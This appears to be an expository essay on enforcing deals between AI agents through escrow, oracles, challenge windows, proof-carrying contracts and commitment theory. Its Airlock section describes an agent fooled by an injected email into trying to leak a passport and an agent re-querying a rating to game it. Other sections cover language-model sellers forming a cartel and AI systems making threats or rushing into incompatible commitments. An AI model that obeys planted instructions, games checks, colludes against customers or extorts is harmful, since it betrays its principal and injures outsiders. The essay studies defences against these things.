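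This is right for that example because the contract can check the work itself. Sales of digital goods can work similarly. *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (2018) describes a contract in which a buyer and a seller of data each put down a deposit. If the seller sends false data, the contract can detect the cheating. If the buyer lies about what it received, the contract pays the seller and takes the buyer's deposit. But if the buyer reports garbage, the contract takes both deposits and the payment, so a party willing to lose its own deposit can destroy the other's.

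A smart contract can't check whether a steel part has arrived. Every computer that maintains the blockchain has to run the program and get the same result, so the program can't look up a courier's website, which might give different answers at different times. Someone has to report the delivery to the blockchain, and developers call a service that does this an oracle. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019) similarly notes that a blockchain network needs an outside sensor or person to establish whether a seller shipped a purchased item.

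*Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (2025) argues that oracles bring back the trust in intermediaries that blockchains were meant to remove. Attackers have exploited this trust. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), financial services running on blockchains lost over $400 million in 41 oracle attacks in 2022.

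For the buyer's trade, this means that e depends on the oracle, however secure the blockchain is. The buyer could require two out of three reporters to confirm delivery. If each reporter wrongly confirms delivery 20% of the time, independently of the others, a false proof passes about 10% of the time. But if all three copy the same courier's tracking page, they will make the same mistakes, such as confirming delivery of an empty box sent with a genuine tracking number, and e will still be 20%.

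A smart contract removes the risk that a human escrow agent will keep the money. Schwartzbach mentions illegal online markets whose operators disappeared with everything their customers had in escrow.

### Paying unless someone objects

Checking every delivery may cost too much. The agents can instead agree on a challenge window, a fixed period in which anyone can show that a delivery breaks the terms. If nobody does, the delivery counts as accepted.

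Sharma (2026), in *PACT*, proposes rules for contracts between agents that combine a challenge window with escrow and a bond. PACT is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It is the proposal of one independent author and not a standard, and Sharma knows of no agents or services exchanging messages under it. By default, a contract runs as follows:

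1. The buyer and the supplier sign the terms, including the price, the bond, a deadline and the test that will decide whether the work is acceptable. The terms contain a hash of the test, so neither side can swap it later.
2. A service called the facilitator takes the buyer's money, the supplier's bond and a separate fund to pay for checking. It applies the rules but may not judge the work.
3. The supplier delivers, and an independent verifier runs the agreed test. If the work passes, the facilitator pays the supplier.
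4. The challenge window opens, for one hour in Sharma's example. A successful challenge overturns the verdict. Otherwise, the supplier gets its bond back when the window closes, provided that any subcontracts have been settled.

If the deadline passes with no delivery, the buyer gets its money back and the facilitator takes compensation from the bond. The draft also allows contracts that pay immediately on delivery, or only after the challenge window closes without a successful challenge.

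Sharma's condition for honest work is

**q × ((P − E) + B) ≥ C,**

where P is the price, C is the supplier's cost, B is the bond and q is the chance that someone detects and proves cheating in time. E is the amount that the facilitator has paid out before any verdict. With P = 70, C = 50, q = 0.5 and E = 0, the bond has to be at least 30, the same result as before. If the facilitator pays the whole 70 on delivery, the bond has to be at least 100, because the supplier no longer has the price to lose.

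The facilitator doesn't know the supplier's cost, so it has to assume the cost could be as high as the price, and it asks for a bond of 70 instead of 30. An honest supplier that keeps its cost secret therefore has to tie up more than twice as much money as it would if the facilitator knew the cost. Sharma also criticises the common practice of setting bonds at 10% of the price, which deters cheating only if someone proves it more than 90% of the time.

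All of this depends on q, and a challenge window doesn't ensure that anyone looks. Someone who discovers the fraud may also take a bribe to stay silent. If the supplier stands to lose a bond of 30 and an unpaid price of 70, it would pay up to 100 to avoid a challenge, so it can outbid any smaller reward. PACT makes bribery more expensive by paying the full reward to everyone who independently finds the fraud. It also lets the buyer bring a challenge itself. Sharma acknowledges that a determined supplier can still bribe a single discoverer, so PACT doesn't let a contract rely on outside challengers alone.

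When a challenge succeeds, the buyer gets back any money that the facilitator hasn't yet paid out. The challenger recovers its costs from the checking fund. The bond then compensates the buyer first and pays the challenger's reward second. By default, neither the buyer nor the supplier receives what remains, because a buyer that could profit from a failed delivery would have a reason to invent one.

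PACT doesn't prevent the facilitator from keeping all the money, but it leaves the victims with signed evidence. A short window also doesn't protect against defects that appear slowly. An hour is long enough to test a dataset, but a part made of inferior steel might not crack for months.

### Contracts that check every action

Escrow protects the payment, but it doesn't control what an agent does while it works. A travel agent's software might overspend its client's budget or leak a passport before anyone decides whether to pay its fee. Ciliberto and colleagues' proof-carrying contracts, published in October 2026, are designed to prevent such breaches. Before an agent can use a tool, such as one that books a hotel, it has to supply a mathematical proof that using the tool will comply with the contract.

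Their main example, the three-night trip described earlier, is a contract between a family's agent and a travel agency's agent. It contains:

- **Clauses**, which must hold at every moment. The agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees. It may send the passport only to the consulate. Every hotel it books must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, from a model and prompt that both sides fixed when they signed.
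- **Tools**, which are the only actions the agent can take: rating a hotel, booking it, downloading email, sending the passport and asking for payment.
- **A goal**, which is a confirmed booking for each night and a granted visa. When the agent proves that it has reached the goal, the agency receives €300 from escrow. This money is separate from the travel budget.
- **An ending**, which refunds the €300 if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass.

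The agency's agent runs inside the Airlock, a sealed software environment that holds the passport and the €300. The agent can reach the outside world only through the contract's tools. Anyone can host the Airlock, because both sides use attestation to check which software it is running.

Each tool has a model, which lists everything that might happen while the tool runs. When an agent books a hotel, for example, the hotel might accept, refuse or not answer. The model must include every outcome that can occur, though it may also include some that never do. It also has to cover changes the agent doesn't cause, such as a hotel cancelling an earlier booking.

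The Airlock uses the model to write the exact statement that the agent has to prove, called the obligation. Let v be the information the agent can see, C the clauses, i the details of the request, and D(i, s, s′) the model's statement that the request could lead from situation s to situation s′. The obligation is that, for every s that fits v and satisfies C,

**at least one s′ satisfies D(i, s, s′), and C holds in every such s′.**

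In other words, the contract will hold whatever the agent can't see and whatever happens next. At least one outcome must exist because, if the model didn't cover a request, it would list no outcomes, and "every outcome keeps the contract" would be trivially true.

Finding a proof takes time, and the situation may change in the meantime, so the proof also has to cover a set number of the routine steps that the Airlock carries out while it waits. If the agent hasn't found a proof by the end of those steps, it has to start again from newer information.

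### One rejected booking and one accepted

Hotel Belvedere pays the agency a commission, so the agent tries to book it for the first night at €260.

1. The Airlock writes the obligation. One possible outcome is that the booking succeeds, and this would break the clause on ratings because Belvedere has no recorded rating. The statement is false, so no valid proof exists. The Airlock rejects the agent's attempted proof and doesn't contact the hotel.
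2. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again, hoping for a better one, but the Airlock returns the recorded answer.
3. The agent tries Hotel Aurora, which gets an 8, and asks to book it for €900. If the booking succeeds, total commitments will be €900, which is below €2,000, and if it fails they will be zero. Both outcomes keep the contract. The agent proves this, the Airlock accepts the proof, and the booking goes ahead.

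The agent now has €1,100 left for the other two nights. It later downloads an email with instructions to send the passport to an unknown address. The agent is fooled and tries to send it, but the Airlock blocks the request because the address isn't the consulate's. The Airlock only has to check the proof, so it doesn't need to recognise the email as an attack or Belvedere as a conflict of interest.

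When the agent asks for its €300 before the visa has arrived, the Airlock rejects the request. Once the agent has all three bookings and the visa, it can prove the goal, and the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family. The family therefore can't withhold the fee after the agency has done the work.

The Airlock enforces the budget by recording the maximum charge for each payment before it sends the instruction, because the payment company can charge the account as soon as it receives the instruction. The recorded total can never exceed €2,000, so if the payment company respects the limit on each instruction, the actual charges can't exceed €2,000 either. This holds even for charges that arrive after the contract has ended. However, the record stays in place when a request gets no answer, so a booking that never went through can still use up part of the budget.

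### What the theorems guarantee

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions:

- The clauses hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, including in the middle of an action.
- The agency gets paid only if the goal holds when the payment begins.
- If the contract has a deadline, the payment or the refund begins by then.

These guarantees hold for every agent, including a malicious or hijacked one, because the proofs don't depend on how the agent thinks. A computer has checked the proofs in Lean.

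The guarantees do depend on everything around the agent. The proof checker and the Airlock's own software have to work as specified. Three further assumptions are more likely to fail in practice:

A tool's model has to cover everything that can happen, and the Airlock's records have to match what has actually happened. A signed confirmation shows that the booking service sent it, but the hotel may still give the room to somebody else. If that happens before the agent asks for payment, the agency could collect €300 for a trip that lacks a room for one night.

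The Airlock requires **isolation**, meaning that the agent must have no other way to act on anything the contract protects. If the agency's agent also has the password to the payment account, it can spend the family's money without going through the Airlock.

The clauses have to express what the parties want, because the Airlock will enforce even a contract that lets the agent book a useless trip.

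The theorems also don't guarantee that the agent will finish the job. An agent that can't find a proof can't act, and doing nothing doesn't break any clause. Ciliberto and colleagues have built the system but not yet evaluated it in practice, so although the mathematics is strong evidence that the design is sound, there is no evidence yet that it is practical. They say an evaluation should measure how often contracts capture the intended task, whether agents find proofs in time and what the whole process costs. It should also report how many actions the Airlock rejects, because a system could prevent every violation by rejecting every action.

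For the machine part, the goal could be a delivery record and a passing laboratory report, both with valid signatures. The Airlock would then release the 70 exactly when those records were in place. But the Airlock can't make the factory produce anything, because the factory is outside it, and a false laboratory report would still trigger the payment. So the limit of 2/7 on e applies here too.

### Do simpler programs do the job?

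Most systems that restrict agents use fixed permission rules. A rule for the travel contract might cap each night at €600, which would keep three nights within the €2,000 budget at €1,800 or less. But it would also reject a plan that costs €900 for the first night and €500 for each of the other two, although the total is only €1,900. A proof-carrying contract allows this plan because the agent only has to show that each booking keeps the total below €2,000.

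Ciliberto and colleagues prove a general version of this. Given the same models and information, any rule that never allows an unsafe action allows only actions whose obligation is true. For some contracts, no program can decide in every case whether the obligation is true, so every fixed rule of this kind must reject some safe actions. An agent may still be able to prove that a particular action is safe, and the Airlock can check that proof.

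Fixed rules work better than the budget example suggests. A few lines of ordinary code could keep a running total, refuse any booking that would take it above €2,000, and accept the €900 plan without any proofs. Similar code would work for most simple purchases. Proofs become worthwhile when the clauses interact in ways that are hard to write as a rule, or when the agent needs freedom to act in ways the rule's author can't anticipate.

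Simple programs can also set prices. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) describes a demonstration in which language models search for offers and ask questions, but ordinary code handles the binding steps. The buyer's side submits a secret maximum price and the seller's side a secret minimum. The program takes the buyer's maximum or the list price, whichever is lower, and compares it with the seller's minimum. If it is below the minimum, there is no deal. Otherwise, the program sets the price halfway between the two. A travel package with a minimum of $910 and a maximum of $1,000 sells for $955. After the buyer approves, the program holds the money, confirms that the package is available and issues a receipt.

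For the machine part, the supplier's minimum is 50 and the buyer's maximum is 100, so the price would be 75. The program saves both agents from haggling, and neither language model can give away too much. But as Cognizant acknowledges, it gives the parties no reason to state their true limits. If the buyer states a maximum of 80, it pays 65 instead of 75. If the supplier exaggerates too, stating a minimum of 85, there is no deal and they lose the surplus of 50.

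The price can also reveal the supplier's secret minimum. A buyer that submitted 100 and sees a price of 75 can work out that the minimum was 50, as long as the list price was at least 100. The buyer can use this the next time it orders.

Cognizant's program covers only the price, not quality or late delivery. It can settle what the buyer pays, but the buyer still needs an escrow and a reliable check to avoid paying for a part that never arrives. Those simple tools are probably enough for a single part at 70. The Airlock is better suited to an agent that spends weeks handling someone else's money and documents.

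## When does the power to commit do harm?

Suppose an escrow and a reliable test have removed the risk of cheating on the machine part, and the two agents only have to agree on a price between 50 and 100. If the supplier's agent binds itself to refuse anything below 95, and the buyer's agent can see this, the buyer has to choose between a gain of 5 and nothing. But if the buyer's agent has meanwhile bound itself to pay at most 55, neither can back down, and they lose the surplus of 50.

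Suppose also that two agents who stay flexible would agree on 75. The supplier's gain comes first:

| | Buyer insists on 55 | Buyer stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier insists on 95** | 0, 0 | 45, 5 |
| **Supplier stays flexible** | 5, 45 | 25, 25 |

Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Insisting is the better choice only against a flexible opponent. If the supplier's agent thinks there is a probability p that the buyer's agent has already bound itself, it expects to earn 45(1 − p) by insisting and 5p + 25(1 − p) by staying flexible. Insisting is better whenever p is below 0.8, so a self-interested agent may insist even when the deal will probably fail.

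### Racing to commit first

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that agents who care only about the consequences of their actions will want to commit as early as possible. Such an agent gives in to any commitment it has learned about, because resisting gains it nothing, and exploits anyone it expects to give in. Each agent therefore does best by committing before it learns what the other has done, which is also when it knows least.

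An agent can win this race without acting first. If the buyer's agent can predict from the supplier's code that the supplier will insist on 95, the buyer's agent is in the weaker position even before the supplier acts.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each commit early on to punish anyone who bullies them, but they use different formulas for a fair division. When they meet years later, each regards the other's reasonable request as bullying, and they go to war. Kokotajlo answers the objection that people rarely fight like this by arguing that an AI system can commit simply by changing its code, can prove more easily that it has done so, and may be harder to retaliate against. This argument is convincing for short programs that others can read and verify, but less so for today's language-model agents, which often don't do what they say they will. Kokotajlo described the claims as "weakly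 held" and was not certain that the problem is big.

Agents can make incompatible commitments simply because they cannot check each other's commitments in time. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) gives the example of two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If each does this before it can verify what the other has done, they find out too late that the demands add up to 120%.

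DiGiovanni points out that an agent invites exploitation if it guards against clashing demands by promising to withdraw its own. If the supplier's agent will drop its 95 whenever the buyer's agent has bound itself, the buyer's agent can exploit this simply by binding itself to 55.

### Can capable agents avoid the race?

One answer is to refuse unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose the buyer's agent considers a price of 75 fair, which would give the supplier 25. A price of 95 would give the supplier 45, so the buyer's agent accepts it with a probability slightly below 25/45, or about 0.56. Demanding 95 then earns the supplier slightly less on average than the 25 it would get at the fair price. But this deters only a supplier that learns of the policy before it commits. If the supplier has already committed to 95, expecting the buyer's agent to give in, the deal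 fails about 44% of the time.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI means artificial superintelligence) argues that the parties have plenty of time to think, because the main deadline is when they read each other's commitments, which they can postpone. It recommends that each side choose its demand without looking at the other's and add a rule that limits the damage if the demands overlap.

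In the post's example, both sides demand 51% of a pie. Each side's rule destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, and then another 0.5% for every 1% by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each ends up with 47%, so an overlap of 2% costs them 6% of the pie instead of all of it. If both sides demand T% and apply the same rule, each keeps

**200 − 3T**

per cent. That is 20% each when both demand 60%, and nothing once both demand two-thirds or more. The rule therefore makes small misjudgements survivable, but it wouldn't rescue the sale of the machine part, where each agent is demanding 90% of the surplus.

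Within days, the post's author reported a possibly fatal flaw. It seems sensible to make an exception and yield to an opponent that bound itself before it could have known about the exception, but doing so makes binding oneself blindly a winning strategy again.

### Contracts that remove a player's own options

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) gives a precise model of what smart contracts add to a game. The game is a tree in which each branching point belongs to one player and each branch is a move. A player who deploys a contract cuts off some of its own branches, and everyone can see which ones are gone. Nothing else about the contract matters to the other players.

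The sale of the part makes a small example. The buyer's agent makes one offer of 55, 75 or 95, and the supplier's agent accepts or refuses:

| Contracts, in order of deployment | Price | Supplier's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 5 | 45 |
| Supplier only | 95 | 45 | 5 |
| Supplier, then buyer | 95 | 45 | 5 |
| Buyer, then supplier | 55 | 5 | 45 |

Without contracts, the supplier's agent would accept any of the three prices, because refusing earns it nothing. The buyer's agent knows this and offers 55.

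**Only the supplier has a contract.** The contract rules out accepting 55 or 75. The buyer's agent can now gain 5 by offering 95 or nothing by offering less, so it offers 95. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach prove that a single contract always gives the same result as a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits first and the others respond.

**Both have contracts.** The first contract can now depend on the second. If the supplier's contract comes first, it could commit the supplier to refuse every offer unless the buyer's contract binds the buyer to offer 95. Economists call this a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader announces how it will react to each thing the follower might do. If the buyer's contract comes first, it can commit the buyer to offer 55 whatever contract the supplier deploys, and the supplier does best to accept.

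The agent that deploys its contract first gets 45 of the surplus of 50. If the agents could use any whole-number price, it would get 49. Deploying first is never a disadvantage in this model, because an agent can always deploy an empty contract that commits it to nothing.

In the model, no deals fail, because the second player always knows about the first contract and gives in. Deals fail when both contracts become binding before either side can read the other's. Contracts that everyone can read immediately should therefore lead to unequal prices more often than to failed deals.

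### Which designs resist such contracts?

A game is Stackelberg resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when players can deploy contracts, in any order. In *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) tested two escrow designs that serve the same purpose and found that only one is resilient.

The vulnerable design is for digital goods. Suppose a dataset is worth 100 to a buyer, the price is 70, and each side puts down a deposit of 20:

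1. The seller publishes a hash of the dataset and pays in its deposit. The buyer pays in 90, which covers the price and its own deposit.
2. The seller uploads a file. If the buyer accepts it, the seller gets the 70 and both get their deposits back.
3. If the buyer disputes the file, the escrow program compares its hash with the published one. The side that was right gets 90 and the other loses its deposit.

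Without other contracts, the seller sends the real file, the buyer accepts it, and the buyer gains 30. Suppose instead that the seller first deploys a contract that will send a wrong file unless the buyer's own contract commits it to dispute the real file. If the buyer refuses, it gets its money back and gains nothing. If it complies, it gets a dataset worth 100 but loses 90, for a gain of 10. So it complies, and loses its deposit by disputing a file it knows is real.

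The seller earns 70 either way, so it gains nothing from this attack. The proof assumes that a player who earns the same from two outcomes will choose the one that hurts the others. That is a strong assumption about an ordinary seller, but a seller that could also demand a side payment could profit from a version of the same threat.

Schwartzbach's own design is the resilient one. It turns disputes into bets that an arbiter decides. The arbiter sometimes makes mistakes, so a seller that forced the buyer into a false dispute might lose it, and the seller therefore has nothing to gain from such a threat. Both designs take the price as given, so neither prevents a supplier from committing to a price of 95 before the escrow starts.

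Landis and Schwartzbach also prove that a game that is resilient when several players have contracts stays resilient when fewer do. Giving an extra player a contract can defeat an attack, but only if that player commits early enough. A player who commits last can't credibly threaten to act against its own interests, because by then it knows it will have to follow through.

Checking a design is easy with two players who can see every move, but intractable in general with more players or hidden moves. The agents' operators would do better to choose an escrow that someone has already analysed than to ask an agent to analyse a new one during a deal.

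### Deals at an outsider's expense

Contracts can also help a group cooperate against an outsider. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes how blockchain users could do this to miners, who assemble transactions into blocks and collect fees for including them. Users normally bid against each other for the limited space in each block.

In a simplified case, a block has room for two transactions, and three users value a place at 10, 9 and 8. Competition normally pushes the price to about 8, so the miner earns about 16. But the third user can deploy a contract that takes one place for almost nothing if the other two users commit to drawing lots for the second, with the winner also paying almost nothing. If they don't commit, the contract bids as usual. The lottery is worth 5 and 4.5 to them on average, while bidding would gain them only 2 and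 1, so they agree. All three users gain, and the miner earns almost nothing.

The attack fails if one user values a place far more than the others do. A user who values it at 100 gains 92 by outbidding the others and only 50 on average from the lottery, so it would refuse the lottery. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that, for two common statistical distributions, the users' values are almost certainly close enough for the attack to work when there are many transactions and congestion is at certain levels. The attack also works against EIP-1559, the fee system that Ethereum uses. These results are about a model and don't show that users have organised such an attack.

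Price-fixing works the same way. Suppose two suppliers can both make the part for 50. Competition would bring the price down to just over 50 and leave the buyer with almost the whole surplus. If they agree to charge 95 and each wins half the orders, each earns 22.5 per order on average. A supplier that undercuts to 94 wins every order and earns 44, which is 21.5 more than it earns by keeping the agreement. A contract that fines a supplier 22 for undercutting makes this unprofitable, so the price stays at 95 and the buyer's gain falls to 5.

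Language models can make this kind of agreement. The sellers in CoopEval's Traveler's Dilemma did so once they had contracts, which shows that an enforcement tool works as well for a cartel as for an honest trade. The game had no customers for the models to consider, so the result doesn't show that a model would knowingly cheat real customers.

Courts generally refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, and most countries prohibit them. This normally makes a cartel fragile, because its members can't sue one that undercuts the rest. A smart contract can fine that member without a court if every member deposits money in it beforehand. Competition authorities can read the contract if it is public, but the members could run the same terms privately on protected hardware.

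### Threats to do harm

A supplier that insists on a price of 95 threatens only to walk away, which leaves the buyer no worse off than if the two had never met. An extortionist threatens the victim with something worse than no deal. Ransomware, for example, is a malicious program that encrypts someone's files and unlocks them only in exchange for payment.

Carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, so the victim has reason to suspect a bluff. A binding commitment to carry it out removes that doubt. Commitment can also help the victim, if the victim first binds itself never to give in. But if both sides bind themselves, the threatener carries out the threat and both lose.

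One proposal aims to make such collisions harmless. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless Bob leaves a local market. Bob can give his AI agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that exists only to attract threats. He makes the agent care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertising. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success and at the same cost. If Bob's agent refuses and Alice burns the money, Bob is not harmed.

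Bob can still lose the market, because his agent gives in as often as before. The idea also works only if Alice believes that the agent treats both threats alike. Even then, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat unless the agent is slightly less willing to give in to threats of real harm.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested ways of building this into language models, using 101 scenarios that each paired an ordinary threat with an equally costly threat to burn money:

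- **Prompting:** the instructions explain the surrogate goal and ask the model to adopt it.
- **Fine-tuning:** further training teaches the model to answer both kinds of threat in the same way.
- **Three steps:** the model decides whether a message contains a threat to burn money, rewrites it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and responds to the rewritten version. A fresh conversation for each step prevents the model from refusing because it knows the original threat was harmless. In one variant, the researchers also trained the model to do the rewriting.

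Fine-tuning and the three-step method matched the model's normal responses about equally well, and both did so far better than prompting. The three-step method had the fewest side effects, because it leaves messages without such threats unchanged. Prompting and fine-tuning sometimes changed the model's behaviour in unrelated situations. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, a very old model, so newer models may follow a plain prompt more reliably. The experiments didn't test whether a real threatener would believe the agent and switch to the harmless threat.

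### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, which DiGiovanni describes as a change to how agents bargain that makes them all better off whatever their original strategies were. For example, two sides could agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Each would make the same demands as before, but a failure to agree would do less harm.

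The simplest reform in the buyer's trade would be to sell at 75 whenever the two demands clash. But a supplier that expects the buyer to give in would refuse this reform, because it already expects a gain of 45. A safe improvement has to appeal to that supplier too.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) solves this by allowing a player's payoffs to change only by multiplying them all by the same positive number and adding the same amount to each. The player's choices then compare with one another as they did before, so the players should play the new game as they would have played the old one.

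Payments between the buyer and the supplier can't achieve this here. Each of the three possible deals shares out the full 50, so one player's payoff in a deal can rise only if the other's falls. If a player's payoffs of 5, 25 and 45 have to stay the same, then under the rule the 0 must too.

The two agents can still gain by bringing in an outside investor:

1. They commit to trade in every case. Each still secretly chooses whether to insist, but the choices now decide only how they divide the money.
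2. If they don't both insist, they divide the surplus as in the table at the start. If both insist, they trade anyway but pay the whole surplus of 50 to the holder of a security, a tradable claim to that money. Each is left with 0, as before.
3. They sell this security before they choose, and split the proceeds equally.

If the investor thinks a clash has a 20% chance, the security is worth 10, and each agent gets 5 more in every outcome. The supplier that expected 45 now expects 50, so it agrees.

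The gain is larger when clashes are common. In the equilibrium where both agents choose at random, each insists 80% of the time, so they clash 64% of the time and each earns 9 on average. The security is then worth 32, which raises each agent's average to 25.

The scheme assumes that selling the security doesn't change how the agents play. They must not commit beforehand to clash more often, which would raise the price, or learn the price before they choose. The investor must also have no other influence on them. This last condition could fail, since an investor that earns 50 from a clash has good reason to bribe an agent to insist.

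### Will agents adopt them?

Agents may all decline to adopt an improvement that would benefit everyone if they all used it. If failed bargaining does less harm, agents may demand more, much as an insured driver may take less care. DiGiovanni suggests that an agent should join only if the other side would make the same demands if the agent did not join. But this is hard to verify, because it depends on what the other side would have demanded in a situation that never arose.

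The agents may also disagree about which improvement to use, which brings back the problem of many equilibria. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 actions. Allowing payments made safe improvements larger and much more often available than earlier methods did. Payments also tended to make it harder to choose between improvements, because the players could argue over how to divide the gain.

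*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies when agents who can read each other's programs would each choose to take part. Under the paper's conditions, no agent ends up worse off than if it had fully given in to the other side. The two agents here would each get at least 5 instead of 0. The result depends on assumptions about agents' beliefs, in particular that they don't expect others to punish them for taking part. DiGiovanni says that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

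Committing too early can also do harm. If the supplier's agent has already bound itself irrevocably to reject any arrangement that earns it less than 45, it can't join the investor scheme. DiGiovanni's agenda therefore focuses on preventing AI systems and their developers from making hasty commitments that rule out such schemes later.

### Conditions and limits on enforcement

Conditional commitments are often safer than unconditional ones. For example, an agent can commit to accept 75 from anyone who makes the same commitment, as programs in a program equilibrium do. Two such agents never clash, but they have to agree on 75 in advance.

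Adding a condition can also make a threat worse, as when the threat is meant to punish the other side for making its own commitment. Landis and Schwartzbach use as an example the secret letters in which British prime ministers tell submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Suppose an enemy could read the letter and had already committed its forces to attack if it called for retaliation. The prime minister would have to choose between provoking an attack and leaving the country defenceless.

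A waiting period would prevent some accidents. If commitments became binding only after ten minutes, two agents with incompatible demands could discover the clash and withdraw. Each would still prefer that the other withdraw, so the race might just move to the end of the waiting period.

Institutions can refuse to enforce harmful commitments, as courts do with agreements made under duress. An escrow service could reject contracts between competitors that set a minimum price, or contracts that penalise someone for making a commitment of their own. Such contracts are harder to block on a public blockchain, where anyone can deploy a program and nobody reviews its purpose.

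A principal doesn't have to wait for such rules. The code that guards its agent's signing key can block signatures on irrevocable price demands, so that an agent caught up in a race can't bind its principal to one. The principal loses some bargaining power as a result.

### Does more power to commit mean more conflict?

One argument for stronger commitments is that the original trade fails without them. Conditional commitments also allow cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and safe Pareto improvements depend on the agents' ability to bind themselves. On this view, better commitments are the remedy for dangerous ones, and DiGiovanni wants the cooperative kinds to develop faster than the others.

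The same tools can also do harm, because they make threats credible and let both sides lock in incompatible demands. Aggressive commitments may also be easier to make than cooperative ones. An agent can bind itself to demanding 95 instantly and on its own, while the investor scheme needs both agents' consent and an outsider's money.

For routine purchases, competition limits the damage. If another supplier sells the part at 75, an agent that has committed to charging 95 loses the sale, and a buyer that fails to agree with one supplier can try the next. The danger is much greater when neither party can turn to anyone else and a failed negotiation can do lasting harm, as between two states or between AI systems that control large resources. Most of these results are proofs about small games, so there is little evidence from real agents either way.
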